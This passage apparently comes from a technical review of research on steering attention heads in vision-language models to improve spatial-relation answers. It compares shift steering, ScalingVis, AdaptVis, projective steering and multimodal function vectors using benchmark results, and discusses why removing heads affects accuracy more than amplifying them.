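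| Ministral | −0.9 | −1.9 | −0.9 |

For InternVL, the average loss on GQA is nearly as large as the average gain on direction questions. The largest single losses were 4.4 points for InternVL and 4.0 for Ministral. A user who wants better spatial answers could limit these losses by steering the model only on spatial questions.

Steering random heads changed general accuracy by no more than 0.1 points on average. The directional heads therefore matter more than random ones for questions unrelated to direction, which is evidence that they are not exclusively spatial. The researchers suggest that steering less strongly might reduce the side effects, but leave this for future work.

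### Sharpening or flattening attention

ScalingVis and AdaptVis, both by Chen and colleagues, change the heads' attention weights instead of scaling their outputs directly. They multiply the attention scores of the visual tokens before the softmax. If two visual tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first receives 2.7 times as much attention as the second. Doubling the scores raises that ratio to 7.4 and sharpens the attention, while halving them lowers it to 1.6 and spreads the attention more evenly. ScalingVis uses the same multiplier for every question. AdaptVis sharpens attention when the model's confidence in its answer is high and spreads it when confidence is low.

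Stöhr and colleagues compared all four methods on their direction questions. The changes in average F1 were:

| Method | Decoder heads changed | Gemma | InternVL | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift steering | 1 to 12 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| ScalingVis | all | +5.9 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| AdaptVis | all | +6.7 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Projective steering | 1 to 12 | +7.2 | +2.0 | +6.3 |

In Gemma, AdaptVis looks nearly as good as projective steering on F1, but it raised accuracy by only 4.1 points, compared with 7.9 for projective steering. F1 can rise without accuracy improving. If a model that always answers "front" starts guessing at random, its accuracy on balanced questions stays at 50%, but its F1 rises from 33% to about 50%. Something similar happened with Gemma on front-behind photographs, where both attention methods raised F1 by 8.4 points and lowered accuracy by 0.2.

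The attention methods also lowered accuracy more on other benchmarks. In the worst case, ScalingVis lowered Gemma's accuracy on VQAv2 from 81.6% to 64.4%. This is consistent with ScalingVis changing every head in the decoder, including those unrelated to spatial relations.

Chen and colleagues' 50-point gain with AdaptVis in LLaVA-1.6 doesn't necessarily conflict with these results. LLaVA is an older model family that started with much lower scores on some of these photographs. Flattening or sharpening attention may help only models that distribute it badly.

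### Inserting a relation

These methods are all meant to improve answers to questions that already name a relation. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether a vector built from a few heads can specify which relation a model should look for. Eric Todd and colleagues introduced such "function vectors" for language models in 2024.

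In the synthetic pictures, one object sits near the middle, with four others above, below, to the left and to the right of it, and a sixth farther away. A prompt contains four example pictures, each with the names of its central object and, say, the object above it. The model has to infer that the relation is "above" and apply it to a fifth picture. Fu and colleagues averaged each head's output at the last token over many such prompts.

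To find the heads that carry the relation, they also wrote prompts whose four examples each show a different relation, so the examples reveal nothing about which one to use. They inserted each head's average output from the consistent prompts into these runs and measured how much the probability of the correct object rose. The function vector for relation $t$ is the sum of the average outputs of the ten most effective heads, the set $A_t$:

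$$v_t = \sum_{(l,j)\in A_t}\bar{a}^{\,t}_{l,j}$$

Here $l$ is the head's layer and $j$ its number within that layer. The researchers then added $v_t$ to the residual stream in one of the middle layers, at the last token of a prompt with no examples. Such a prompt doesn't specify which relation to use, so picking one of the five other objects at random would be right 20% of the time. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 19.5% without the vector.

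On pictures of objects that had not appeared in the earlier data, the results were:

| Model | Four examples in the prompt | Function vector | Vector after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-4B | 9.4% | 11% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 21.3% | 23.3% | 72.2% |

The vectors taken directly from the heads worked slightly better than giving the model examples, but Qwen's 23.3% is still close to guessing. The big improvement came from training the vector on 1,000 labelled pictures while leaving the model unchanged. Qwen3-VL-4B can therefore find the object in the right place when given the right vector. It is less clear whether much of that vector comes from the original heads, and training from a random starting vector would help settle this.

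The four relation vectors also differ much less in OpenFlamingo than in Qwen. In OpenFlamingo, every pair has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, so the vectors may mostly encode something common to the whole task, such as answering with the name of an object. In Qwen, the similarity is 0.01 between "above" and "below" and 0.14 between "left" and "right".

Fu and colleagues also combined the vectors to represent diagonal relations. They used one example of a relation, such as an object above and to the right of another, to weight each of the four vectors by how strongly it led the model to the correct object. Inserting the weighted sum raised Qwen's accuracy on new pictures to 45.1%, compared with 28.7% with four examples in the prompt. For OpenFlamingo, the figures were 16.8% and 8.1%.

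### Why removal has larger effects

Removing heads changes accuracy far more than amplifying them does. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the spatial perception heads lowered accuracy on spatial steps by 22.35 points, while steering them raised it by 1.85. On VSR, removing them lowered accuracy by 40.71 points and steering them raised it by 1.25.

Amplifying the heads helps less than removing them hurts, partly because accurate models have more to lose than to gain. But Qwen could have gained 37.5 points on VSR and gained only 3% of that, while it lost 65% of its original score when the heads were removed. Some of that loss probably reflects unusable answers rather than lost spatial ability, which makes the contrast look larger than it is.

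The two interventions also differ greatly in size. Removal eliminates 99.9% of a head's output, while shift steering moves it by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Larger interventions can have large effects. Forcing Qwen3-VL-8B's gaze heads onto a chosen comic panel, for example, made the model describe that panel up to 83% of the time. However, the researchers had picked the panel, so the model didn't need to work out where to look.

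Amplifying a head can't supply information that the head doesn't have. Removing a head that an answer depends on is enough to ruin the answer, but amplifying that head helps only if it was too weak and the information reaching it is correct. If the error arises earlier, intervening there may be more effective, for instance by strengthening the position signal in all visual tokens, as in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision–Language Models*.

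Projective steering would allow a fairer comparison between removing and amplifying a head's left-right signal. Setting $\alpha = -1$ removes the signal and leaves the rest of the output intact, 0 changes nothing, and 2.75 produces the gains reported above. Stöhr and colleagues tested strengths from 0 to 8. Extending the range down to −1 would measure both effects on the same heads, questions and scale.
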